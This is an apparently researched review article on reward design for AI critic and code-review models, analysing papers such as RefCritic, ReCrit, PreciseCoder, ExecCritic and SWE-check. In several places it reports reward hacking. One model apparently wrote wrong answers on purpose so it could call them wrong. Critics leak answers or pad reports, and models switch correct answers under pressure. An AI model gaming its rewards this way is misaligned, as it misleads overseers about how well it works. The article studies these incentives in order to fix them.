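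The team also tested whether to combine the two rewards or keep them separate. In the combined version, the critic could earn the reward for its box only if it had correctly called the image flawed. The separate version rewarded verdicts on all images and used extra copies of the flawed ones to reward boxes alone. Separating the rewards raised the two scores slightly, to 0.668 and 0.680, probably because the critic could learn to locate errors even when its verdicts were still poor. But it also removed the multiplication that closed DeepSeek's loophole, so a critic with the right verdict earns the full verdict reward whatever region it marks.

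### How many reported flaws are invented

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a method for training models to meet written requirements, adopts DeepSeek's three-part reward. It also uses a meta-verifier to score each reported issue separately and discards those below a threshold. Ball claims that meta-verification lowered the rate of hallucinated issues from 19% to 4%. This is weak evidence that meta-verification works, because he doesn't name the dataset, the number of issues or who judged them. If the meta-verifier was also the judge, removing the issues it doubts would automatically lower the rate. Ball also doesn't report how many real issues the filter discarded. If it discarded none, it would have had to remove about 82% of the hallucinated ones to achieve this result.

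*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The larger model criticised 85 of the small model's solutions at several stages of completion, without seeing the correct answers. All 85 ended in a wrong answer. A third model, which had the correct answers, then labelled each claimed error as a new mistake, a consequence of an earlier one, a restatement of an earlier one, or no error at all.

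Between 73% and 81% of the claims fell into the first three categories, so roughly one in four or five was false. The share of false claims stayed about the same whether the larger model could complete the solution correctly from that point 93% of the time or only 7%. The larger model could apparently recognise mistakes in solutions it usually failed to complete correctly, which fits the idea that judging is easier than solving. But the judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the paper acknowledges that people might disagree with some of the judge's labels.

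These labels could serve as a training reward for critics. Unlike DeepSeek's ratings, they separate an original mistake from its consequences. The reward would have to treat restatements differently, or a critic could score higher by repeating itself, as happened with Wang and colleagues' F1 reward. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* uses the labels only to measure the critic. During training, the critic is given only wrong or unfinished solutions, so it never has to recognise a correct one.

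## ReCrit, PreciseCoder and related work: rewarding a critic by what its criticism changes

DeepSeek's meta-verifier reads a critique to decide whether the reported flaw exists. Another way to test a criticism is to revise the answer in response and see whether it gets better or worse. An accurate description of a real flaw should help a model correct a wrong answer, while an invented flaw may make it abandon a right one, as when a reviewer's irrelevant objection led a model to change 17 to 7. If a program can check the answer before and after the revision, the change can serve as a reward without anyone judging the criticism itself.

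### Paying for successful revisions

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, first showed that a critic can give better verdicts without becoming much more useful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on critiques from a larger model, keeping only those with the right verdict. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME25), the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its answers using these critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The team found that many right verdicts came from flawed reasoning and that the suggestions were often vague. The 80.6% may also overstate the critic's ability to judge answers, since calling every answer wrong would have scored 85.6% if only 14.4% were right.

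The team then trained the critic with GRPO and a reward in two parts:

R = R_verdict + λ · R_revision

R_verdict is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the critic correctly calls a solution wrong, the model that wrote it makes eight revisions using the critic's suggestions, and R_revision is the share that reach the right answer. In all other cases R_revision is 0. With λ at 1, a critique that leads to six correct revisions receives a reward of 1.75, while one that leads to none receives 1.

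RefCritic tests only half of the principle of rewarding a critic by what its criticism changes. It measures how often criticism fixes wrong answers but not how often it makes correct answers wrong, because the reward on a correct solution doesn't depend on what a false alarm would do to the answer.

Revisions take a lot of compute to generate, so the team trained on the verdict reward alone for 600 steps before adding the revision reward for another 300. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen model's answers after one round of criticism and revision. The model revised an answer only if the critic called it wrong.

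| Critic | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised training only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, trained for longer | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both critics had a second stage of training. The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and most of the total gain came from the verdict reward. With a stronger starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, adding the revision reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME25 and lowered it slightly on the other two sets.

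### Why a successful revision may not be the critic's doing

A model may correct its answer without help from the critique. If it would fix a wrong answer half the time when told only to try again, every critique that correctly calls the answer wrong receives a reward of about 1.5, even if it describes an imaginary flaw.

If all the critiques with the right verdict in a GRPO group get the same unearned bonus, it doesn't favour one explanation over another. But if the content of the critiques doesn't affect the model's revisions, the remaining differences in reward between them are due to luck, and training reinforces whichever critiques happened to precede successful revisions.

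The unearned bonus can also bias the verdict, because it is available only for "wrong". If a solution is flawed with probability f, and a fraction ρ of revisions succeed, calling it wrong earns f · (1 + λρ) on average. Calling it correct earns 1 − f. With λ at 1, "wrong" is the better choice when:

f > 1 / (2 + ρ)

The threshold is 50% if no revisions succeed and drops to 40% if half do, whether or not the critique helped. A capable reviser can therefore make a critic more likely to raise false alarms. Tang and colleagues excluded problems that the model had failed on all eight of its original attempts, so some revisions in their training set could have succeeded without the critique's help. One remedy would be to subtract the success rate of revisions made when the model is told only that its answer is wrong.

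A critic can also solve the problem itself and put the answer in its suggestions. The reviser then only has to copy the answer, and the critique earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes is invented. The Mirror-Critique example that misstated the problem but gave the right answer, 56, could earn a revision reward this way. Tang and colleagues screened their supervised examples for leaked answers, but the revision reward depends only on whether the revised answer is right. Conversely, if the reviser is too weak to use good advice, a critique that identifies the exact error may earn no more than one that invents an error.

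### One revision per critique

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* trains one model both to write answers and to criticise them. "Second-order rollout" means sampling several critiques of each answer, in addition to several answers to each question. The verdict reward is 0.7 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper calls this reward noisy because it doesn't depend on the critic's reasons.

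The model revises the answer n times after reading each critique. If k of the revisions are right, the critique's reward increases by 0.7 · k/n if its verdict was "wrong", or by 0.1 · k/n if its verdict was "correct". A larger n would make the reward less noisy, but the experiments used n = 1 to limit computation.

A single revision is a weak signal of a critique's quality. Suppose a good critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. With one revision each, the good critique scores higher in 36% of comparisons, the bad one scores higher in 16%, and they tie in the rest. With eight revisions each, as in RefCritic, the good critique scores higher in 72% of comparisons and the bad one in 14%.

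The formula also rewards some false alarms, because it doesn't require the original answer to have been wrong. The table gives the total reward with one revision.

| Original answer | Verdict | Revision is right | Revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | "Wrong" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0.1 | 0 |

If the model keeps its right answer after a false alarm, the critic still gets a reward of 0.7, only 0.1 less than for a clean verdict. Suppose the model keeps 90% of its right answers after a false alarm, repairs 30% of its wrong ones after a justified complaint, and never changes an answer after a clean verdict. The critic then gets more reward on average by saying "wrong" whenever it thinks an error is at least 16% likely, compared with a threshold of 50% under the verdict reward alone. RefCritic avoids this by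 rewarding revisions only when the original answer was wrong.

Even so, adding the revision reward improved both the model's answers and its verdicts on problems from MATH. The test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a strong bias towards "wrong" would probably have lowered verdict accuracy. The revision reward was meant to improve the reasons, but the test doesn't show whether it did.

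The paper also found that a model could manipulate its own critic training. When the model learned only from critiques of its newly written answers, it appeared to write wrong answers on purpose and then call them all wrong. Training on a fixed set of answers worked better. When the model was also rewarded for right answers, however, new answers worked better than fixed ones, presumably because writing wrong answers now reduced its reward.

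### ReCrit's four transitions

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards both sides of the principle, but it trains the model that receives the criticism. That model answers a scientific question, receives a short reply, and answers again. The reply comes from templates for challenging the answer, requesting verification or expressing support. It contains no information about the problem, so the model has to determine for itself whether its first answer was right.

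| First answer to second | Name in the paper | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right to right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong to wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right to wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

Xu and colleagues give a smaller reward for keeping a right answer than for correcting a wrong one because they consider keeping a right answer desirable but less informative. The penalty for staying wrong is small because the question may be too hard for the model.

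The lower reward for keeping a right answer doesn't by itself encourage the model to change its answer. Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the reward by 1.6, from +0.6 to −1.0, while correcting a wrong answer raises it by 1.1. If the model finds the right answer half the time when it abandons a wrong one, changing its answer raises the expected reward only when the first answer is less than 26% likely to be right. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the threshold would be 33%.

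GRPO can discourage responses that were right to resist criticism, because it compares attempts that began with different first answers. Suppose all four attempts in a group end with the right answer, two by correcting a wrong first answer and two by keeping a right one. Their rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, so the two corrections get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Comparing only attempts whose first answers were all right or all wrong would avoid this.

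A model could also earn more reward by getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it. ReCrit limits this by focusing the update on the second response. Average first-answer accuracy fell slightly for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 39.2% to 37.9%, and rose slightly for the 9-billion-parameter one, so there is little sign that the models learned to answer wrongly at first.

On three test sets in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after the reply rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger. The table shows how each addition affected the larger model. The middle columns are shares of all questions.

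| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the transition | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| Update focused on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model gives the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased good and bad changes almost equally. Rewarding transitions raised corrections much more, and by the fifth row the model spoiled fewer right answers than before training. The last addition, which Xu and colleagues call finalization, reversed that improvement. It uses a separately trained model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. The full system was more accurate than the untrained model, but it spoiled right answers on 4.6%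 of questions, up from 2.7%. With the smaller model, the rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%.

Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions. With a penalty of 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned correct answers more often.

The four transitions could also be used to reward a critic, with a fixed model revising its answers in response to the criticism. The critic would lose 1.0 if a false alarm led the reviser to change a right answer to a wrong one. But if the reviser had learned to resist bad criticism, most false alarms would leave the right answer in place, and the critic would gain 0.6. The reward would discourage false alarms less as the reviser got better at resisting them, so it would still need a separate penalty for wrong verdicts.

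### PreciseCoder checks which edits were necessary

When a model debugs code, its edits serve as its criticism. Zhan and colleagues found that rewarding a 4-billion-parameter model for passing unit tests raised its pass rate on held-out buggy programs from 36.5% to 55.1%. Any program that passed got full reward, however many correct lines the model had rewritten, and the model's average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during training. On the held-out programs it changed slightly fewer lines than before training (13.8 against 15.3), but a smaller share of those changes were necessary.

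PreciseCoder, the team's method, adds a reward for edits that repair a known fault without changing much else. It requires a reference repair for every training program. To check an edit, the procedure starts with the reference repair, replaces its fix for one fault with the model's edit, and runs the tests. If they pass, the edit repaired that fault. Recall is the share of faults the model repaired, and edit precision is:

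precision = Σ fixᵢ · min(eᵢ, rᵢ + ε) / ℓ

Here fixᵢ is 1 if the model repaired fault i and 0 otherwise. The model changed ℓ lines in total, of which the repair of fault i needs eᵢ. The reference fix is rᵢ lines long, and ε allows a few extra lines.

For example, this function should return an average, but its last line divides by the wrong number:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
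        total += x
    return total / (len(xs) + 1)
```

A model can repair the function by removing the `+ 1`, or it can delete the three lines that compute the total and change the last line to `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. Both versions pass the tests. If each deleted or changed line counts as one change, the second repair makes four changes, but only the change to the last line was necessary. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 100% and its F1 score is 0.4, while the first repair has an F1 score of 1.

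The reward weights the test result at two thirds and F1 at one third. The training method normalises the two parts separately within each group, so that passing programs still rank above failing ones. In about half of the training groups, every attempt passed the tests, so the test reward gave no signal, but F1 was still higher for the smaller repairs.

Penalising the number of changed lines would be simpler, but edit size correlated at only 0.13–0.14 with whether a program passed, since a short edit can easily be wrong. F1 correlated with passing at over 0.62, and among passing programs it also strongly favoured short edits.

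### What happened to correct programs

Zhan and colleagues also asked the models to debug 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last two columns cover the correct programs, and "broken" means the edited program failed its tests.

| Training | Buggy programs fixed | Edit precision | Left unchanged | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 35.8% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
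| Unit tests | 55.1% | 30.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Unit tests and a penalty for long edits | 53.3% | 58.6% | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Unit tests, with correct programs added | 50.6% | 53.9% | 73.7% | 7.9% |

The model trained on unit tests edited 81% of the correct programs but broke only 18%, so a test-based evaluation would not have detected most of its unnecessary edits. PreciseCoder more than doubled the share of correct programs left unchanged, although its training data contained only buggy programs. Results were similar for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models, which left 51.6% and 45.8% unchanged after PreciseCoder training.

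Training on correct programs as well had a much larger effect. In the last row, the team added 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones and rewarded the model for leaving the correct ones unchanged. The trained model left correct programs unchanged 73.7% of the time, but it fixed fewer buggy programs than the model trained on unit tests alone. That run used the ordinary test reward for buggy programs, so combining correct programs with PreciseCoder's reward might preserve more of the debugging skill.

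Many of the unnecessary edits came from the instructions, which said to fix the bugs and labelled the program "Buggy code" even when it was correct. With this prompt, even GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, left only 48.0% of the correct programs unchanged. When the prompt instead said to check for bugs first and return correct code unchanged, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model left 68.3% unchanged, PreciseCoder's model 71.9%, and the model trained on unit tests alone 51.4%. With the fairer prompt, PreciseCoder's advantage over the untrained model is small, but training on unit tests alone still makes the model change more correct programs.

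It is also doubtful whether PreciseCoder's model recognises correct code. The 9-billion-parameter version used its whole thinking allowance of 16,384 tokens on 99% of the correct programs. It left 52% of those unchanged, but only 14% of the few on which it stopped earlier. Zhan and colleagues found that the model proposed many possible bugs and left code unchanged more often when it had proposed more. They interpret this as the model testing and rejecting candidate bugs. But the model usually stopped because it ran out of tokens, so it may not have decided that the code was correct, and how often it leaves correct code unchanged could depend on the size of the allowance.

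PreciseCoder's tendency to leave correct code alone did extend to larger codebases. When the team applied the official fix before an agent started work, the 27-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model broke 8.9% of the repositories, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model and 13.1% for the model trained on unit tests.

### ExecCritic tests the criticism on finished patches

A critic can also express its criticism as a test that the code should pass but doesn't. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write such tests and another to repair the code. The test writer is given the issue and the original code but not the repair agent's attempts, and the repair agent can't change the test to make its own patch look correct. A wrong repair can still pass if both agents misinterpret the issue in the same way.

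During training, the team runs each test on the faulty code, on a reference repair and on up to eight other patches with known labels. The test should accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both tasks:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of correct patches accepted + share of incorrect patches rejected)

Suppose there are two correct patches and six incorrect ones. A test that rejects all six incorrect patches and one of the correct ones classifies 87.5% of the patches correctly, but its balanced accuracy is only 75%. It might wrongly reject the correct patch because it requires an error message that the issue never specified.

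| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the faulty code or fails on the reference repair | 0 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy from 80% to below 100% | 0.5 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy of 100% | 1.0 |

This reward doesn't depend on a reviser, so a bad test can't earn credit just because the repair agent is strong. However, the labelled patches have to include both correct and incorrect ones. If they are all of one kind, the formula counts the missing half as zero, and even a perfect test earns only 0.2.

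Tao and colleagues trained both agents from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with official tests that the agents can't see. Before training, 22.2% of the test writer's attempts produced tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair. This rose to 39.6% after supervised training and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The table shows how tests from different sources affected the share of issues that the repair agents resolved.

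| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official test | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both repair agents did worse with poor tests than with no test. Some of their first patches must have been correct before the feedback led the agents to break them. Since the repair agent stayed the same within each column, this is strong evidence that bad criticism can do net harm. The table doesn't show how many correct patches the agents broke in response to the better tests, because each figure combines successful and harmful revisions.

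The team rewarded the repair agent differently from ReCrit's model, giving 1.5 for a correct first patch and 1.0 for a patch that became correct after feedback. Without the extra reward for a correct first patch, the share of issues resolved by the first patch fell from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the share resolved after feedback fell from 72.6% to 71.4%. This suggests that rewarding early and late success equally weakens an agent's incentive to get the first patch right.

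False alarms also weakened the repair agent's own training. If a training test rejected its final patch, the agent received a reward of only 0.1, even if the official tests showed that the patch was correct. Agents trained with model-written tests resolved 70.9% of issues after feedback, compared with 72.6% for those trained with official tests.

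## SWE-check: a reward that gives full marks for silence on clean code

Tao and colleagues could score a critic's tests because they had a reference repair and labelled patches for every issue. Everyday code changes come with neither. A change may contain several bugs or none, and the critic has to list them in words. In April 2026, Cognition and Applied Compute published a reward for this task. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, and Applied Compute trains specialised models for other companies. Together they trained SWE-check, which reads a developer's latest changes and lists the bugs those changes probably introduced. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, and Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) adds the formulas.

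The team built the training data from public repositories by linking code changes to bugs that later pull requests fixed. In one example, from the open-source project goose, the code looped over a list of extensions while holding a lock. The loop called a function that might wait for the same lock, so the program could hang. A later pull request fixed this by copying the list and releasing the lock before the loop. The label for the original change describes the bug and the fix.

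During training, the model works in a sandbox that contains the repository as it stood at the original change, with the same tools Windsurf provides. It returns a list of bugs with descriptions and fixes, which the scoring procedure compares with the known bugs.

### How a list of bugs is scored

A judge model first checks whether any report combines two separate issues. If one does, the whole list scores 0. The procedure then matches each report to the known bugs and calculates precision and recall for that change. Feng and colleagues don't specify how the matching works, though comparing written descriptions almost certainly requires a judge model too.

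If there are no known bugs and no reports, precision and recall are both 1. If there are known bugs but no reports, or reports but no known bugs, both are 0. The final reward is ½ × precision + recall, so the maximum is 1.5.

| Known bugs | Reports | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 right | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
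| 1 | 1 right, 1 wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 right, 3 wrong | 0.25 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1 right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Correctly judging a change to be clean therefore earns as much as a perfect list of bugs. On a clean change, the first false alarm lowers the reward by the full 1.5, and further ones don't lower it any more. On a buggy change, once the critic has found the bug, false reports lower the reward by less than 0.5 in total, however many there are.

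Without the check for combined issues, a critic could put several guesses into one report, match a known bug with one of them and keep a precision of 1.

Feng and colleagues average precision and recall over changes instead of pooling all the reports, to avoid favouring changes with many bugs over those with few or none. Pooling would also leave out correct verdicts that a change is clean. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the critic's pooled precision was 37%. If each buggy change has one bug and each flag is one report, its precision and recall averaged over changes are both 84.5%.

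A critic that never reports anything would still score higher, at 90%, so the training data needs a larger share of buggy changes than developers normally produce. Neither company has published the share it used.

### From F-beta to half precision plus recall

The team wanted to raise the F-beta score calculated from average precision and average recall. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, but using the F-beta score of each change would optimise the average of those scores, which is a different quantity.

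Suppose one change has five bugs and the critic makes one report, which is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.2. Another change has one bug and the critic makes five reports, one of them correct, so precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. The F0.5 scores are 0.56 and 0.24, which average 0.40. Average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so the F0.5 score calculated from those averages is 0.60. A model trained on the score of each change could improve the average of the F0.5 scores without improving the F0.5 score calculated from average precision and recall.

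A weighted sum of precision and recall doesn't have this problem, because its average is the same weighted sum of the two averages. The team therefore replaced F-beta with a linear approximation around the model's initial average precision P₀ and recall R₀:

F_β ≈ F_β(P₀, R₀) + x · (P − P₀) + y · (R − R₀)

They call this reward linearization. The slopes x and y measure how much F-beta rises for a small increase in precision or recall. Differentiating the formula for F-beta gives:

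x = (1 + β²) · R₀² / (β²P₀ + R₀)²

y = (1 + β²) · β²P₀² / (β²P₀ + R₀)²

Dropping the constants and dividing by y leaves a reward of (x/y) · P + R, where:

x/y = R₀² / (β²P₀²)

Early versions of SWE-check used β = 1. Cognition's employees found that these versions produced many false positives and flagged many harmless changes, so the team switched to β = 0.5. At the same precision and recall, this quadruples the weight on precision relative to recall.

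The companies don't report the model's initial precision (P₀) or recall (R₀), but the published weight of ½ can be used to estimate their ratio. If ½ = 4 · R₀²/P₀², initial recall was about 35% of initial precision. This estimate assumes that the weight is the calculated slope, not a number the team chose for other reasons. With the same starting point and β = 1, the weight on precision would have been ⅛.

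The final reward gives recall twice the weight of precision, although F0.5 is meant to favour precision, because low recall limits the score. At a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.21, F0.5 is 0.44. Raising precision by 0.10 increases it to 0.48, while raising recall by 0.10 increases it to 0.51.

The estimated overall ratio of recall to precision, 0.35, is possible only if some changes in the training data had three or more known bugs. Precision and recall are equal on a clean change. Recall is never lower than precision on a change with one known bug, and it is at least half as high on a change with two. Correct clean verdicts move the ratio towards 1, so they can't have contributed much at the start of training, either because clean changes were uncommon or because the untrained model usually reported bugs in them.

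The approximation becomes less accurate as the model improves. If recall rose from 35% to 50% of precision, the correct weight on precision would double from ½ to 1. If recall equalled precision, it would be 4. A reward that kept the weight at ½ would encourage too many reports. Feng and colleagues found that the slopes didn't change drastically during their runs, so they kept the weights fixed, but they suggest recalculating them if the starting values shift too far.

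### When a report is worth making

Suppose the critic sees one possible bug in an otherwise clean change, and the bug is real with probability p. Reporting it earns 1.5p on average and silence earns 1.5(1 − p), so reporting earns more when p is above 50%.

The threshold for an additional report is lower. If the critic has already reported one bug that is certainly real, correctly reporting a second raises recall from ½ to 1 and increases the reward by 0.5. If the second bug isn't real, reporting it lowers precision from 1 to ½ and reduces the reward by 0.25. With p as the probability that the second bug is real, reporting it raises the expected reward when 0.5p > 0.25(1 − p), that is, when p is above one third.

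With a weight w on precision, a critic benefits from reporting a second bug if the probability that it is real exceeds w / (1 + w). At the weight of ⅛ estimated for β = 1, that threshold is only about 11%, so the change to β = 0.5 should have considerably discouraged padding on buggy changes.

Changing β has much less effect on clean code changes, which were what employees had complained about. When the critic has only one possible bug to report, precision and recall are always equal, so reporting it is worthwhile if it is more than 50% likely to be real, whatever their weights. The weights matter a little when the critic suspects a bug but can't tell which of three places contains it. Reporting all three is worthwhile if the code change is more than 52% likely to contain the bug at a weight of ⅛, or more than 56% at a weight of ½. The companies give no false-alarm rates for the two versions,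 so it isn't clear how much the new β reduced false alarms on clean code.

Silence also earns little expected reward when the critic's estimated probability of a bug is high. If a change has at most one bug, a single report is better than silence when it is more likely to be right than the change is to be clean. For example, if the critic estimates a 10% chance that the change is clean, it should report its best guess even if that guess has only a 20% chance of being right.

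A reward can make guessing more attractive still by penalising silence on flawed work. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenProof*, trained a 9-billion-parameter critic to draw boxes around faults in phone screenshots. It earned 1 for drawing no box on a clean page and lost c for the first box it drew there. On a faulty page, it lost s for drawing nothing and 0.05 for each wrong box. Even a box that is certain to be wrong then pays if the critic's estimate that the page is clean is below:

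(s − 0.05) / (c + s − 0.05)

The team tried different values of c and s, with the following results.

| Training | c | s | A wrong box pays if "clean" is below | Clean pages flagged | General faults found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | – | – | 37% | 57% | 0.18 |
| No penalty for silence | 1.5 | 0 | Never | 18% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Penalty for silence | 1.0 | 0.6 | 36% | 56% | 58% | 0.19 |

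Without the penalty, false alarms halved but the critic found fewer faults. With it, the critic drew about one box per page and flagged more than half of the clean pages. F1 rose slightly, so selecting models by F1 alone would have favoured the critic with the most false alarms. SWE-check's reward has no such penalty. A wrong report on a buggy change scores 0, the same as silence, so a report with no chance of being right never increases the reward.

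Sun and colleagues later stopped relying on the reward to control false alarms. They trained their final critic by supervised learning alone, on data in which 42% of the examples were clean, and kept its findings only when it estimated less than about a 1% chance that the page was clean. They chose this cut-off on separate validation pages to maximise F1 while flagging at most 15% of clean pages. On the test pages, the critic flagged 2% of clean real screenshots and 9% of clean generated ones, with an F1 of 0.48. Google's Gemini 4 Argon flagged 18% of both, with an F1 of 0.37.

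*Sphinx* (2026) discourages extra comments in another way. It rewards a pull request review for covering items on a checklist and reduces the reward as the review grows long relative to a reference.

### How full marks for silence can go too far

The same rule for empty lists has made other critics more likely to report nothing. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained models to mark passages in a generated text that its source documents don't support. A model received a reward of 1 for marking nothing in a fully supported text. Otherwise, its reward was the F1 score between the passages it marked and those that people had marked. *SOPO* (2026) uses the same reward for this task.

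With GRPO, the model increasingly marked nothing, and recall fell while precision stayed high. Su and colleagues attribute this to an empty list being easy to produce and getting full reward on a supported text, while a list of passages loses reward for every small error in where they begin and end. They found that empty lists received higher advantages on average than non-empty ones.

Lowering the reward for silence on clean texts doesn't weaken the training signal, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. If four of eight attempts on a clean text are silent and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, and they stay the same if silence gets 0.5 instead. Su and colleagues therefore halved the advantages on all clean texts. Averaged over three tasks, recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%, and F1 rose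 from 54.2% to 55.9%.

They also tried removing the division and scaling the reward for correct silence. Reducing this reward from 1 to 0.1 raised recall from 45.8% to 52.3% but lowered precision from 64.1% to 53.6%. A reward of 0.5 gave the best F1, 54.7%.

SWE-check's reward has the same imbalance. Silence on a clean change earns 1.5, while correctly reporting one of three known bugs earns 0.83. Yet Feng and colleagues describe the opposite problem, too many false alarms. A shortage of clean changes in the training data could explain the difference and would fit the low starting ratio of recall to precision. The task could also explain it, as could the training algorithm, which the companies don't name.

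### Looking up definitions and answering quickly

Some of SWE-check's false alarms had a simpler cause, the lack of an efficient tool for looking up a variable's definition. Employees noticed that the model kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out with such a lookup. The team added tools for finding definitions and references, both in Windsurf and in the training environment, and trained the model again.

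A lookup can settle whether a suspected flaw is real, which no choice of β could have done. A larger penalty for false alarms can teach a critic to stay silent when it is unsure, but the critic then misses the flaws it rightly suspected.

But lookups take time, and SWE-check has to answer while the developer waits. After training the model for accuracy, the team ran a shorter second phase with a penalty for slowness. They estimated how long each attempt would take from its length and number of rounds of tool calls. The penalty grew with the share of users of an early internal version who had already moved on to another action by that time. Of the 538 invocations in Applied Compute's chart, about half were followed by another user action within 5 seconds and 81% within 30 seconds.

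The model learned to write less and to make more of its tool calls in parallel. Its accuracy barely fell at first but fell more noticeably as it got faster, and the team chose a trade-off between the two. When they combined accuracy and speed in one reward from the start, the model tended to produce fast, shallow analyses that missed real bugs.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar code

Feng and colleagues compared SWE-check with Claude Opus 4.6, which Applied Compute says was the only model that met Cognition's quality requirements. But Opus 4.6 was too slow and expensive to run on demand. The figures below are the developers' own.

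| Test set | F1 gap to Opus 4.6 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same data pipeline | 0.09 | 0 |
| Bugs from Cognition's own code | 0.49 | 0.29 |

On Cognition's own code, training closed about 40% of the gap. The held-out tasks got their labels the same way as the training tasks, so SWE-check could do better on them partly by learning which kinds of bug the labels tend to include. Its larger deficit on Cognition's code suggests some of what it learned was specific to the training data.

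The comparison uses F1, although the team had chosen F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, as its goal. Critics with the same F1 can differ widely in precision. A critic with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.36 has the same F1, 0.50, as one with the two figures reversed, but their F0.5 scores are 0.64 and 0.40. The companies publish neither SWE-check's precision nor the share of clean changes it flags, so readers can't tell from the results whether full marks for silence taught it to leave clean code alone.

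SWE-check is in production as the free option in Cognition's *Quick Review*, a tool for checking local changes before committing them. The tool also offers GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 as paid options for more thorough reviews.

### Real bugs that nobody fixed

Labels taken from later fixes miss bugs that nobody has noticed or bothered to fix. If a change's only bug is one of these, the scoring procedure treats the change as clean, and a critic that reports the bug earns 0.

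This makes the reward stricter than the break-even points suggest. If the labels include only a fraction u of real bugs, the first report on an otherwise clean change raises the expected reward when its probability of being real exceeds 1/(2u), and an additional report does so when its probability exceeds 1/(3u). With 60% of real bugs in the labels, the threshold rises from 50% to 83% for a first report and from 33% to 56% for an additional one. If the labels include less than half of the real bugs, a first report lowers the expected reward even when the critic is certain the bug is real, unless the critic can predict which bugs developers are likely to fix.

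The gap can be large. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 repositories fixed over 18 months, then had coding agents search the original code. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a listed bug. But when a panel of models tried to reproduce samples of the unmatched findings, it confirmed 84% of the sampled findings as real. A person also graded some of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Excluding findings that the person or the panel judged inconclusive, the two agreed on 93%.

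Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of fixes that even a perfect critic, reporting exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would reach a precision of only 26–47% on their list. These agents searched whole repositories, where the bugs had gone unfixed until the search began. Developers may fix bugs in new changes sooner, so SWE-check's labels could be more complete.

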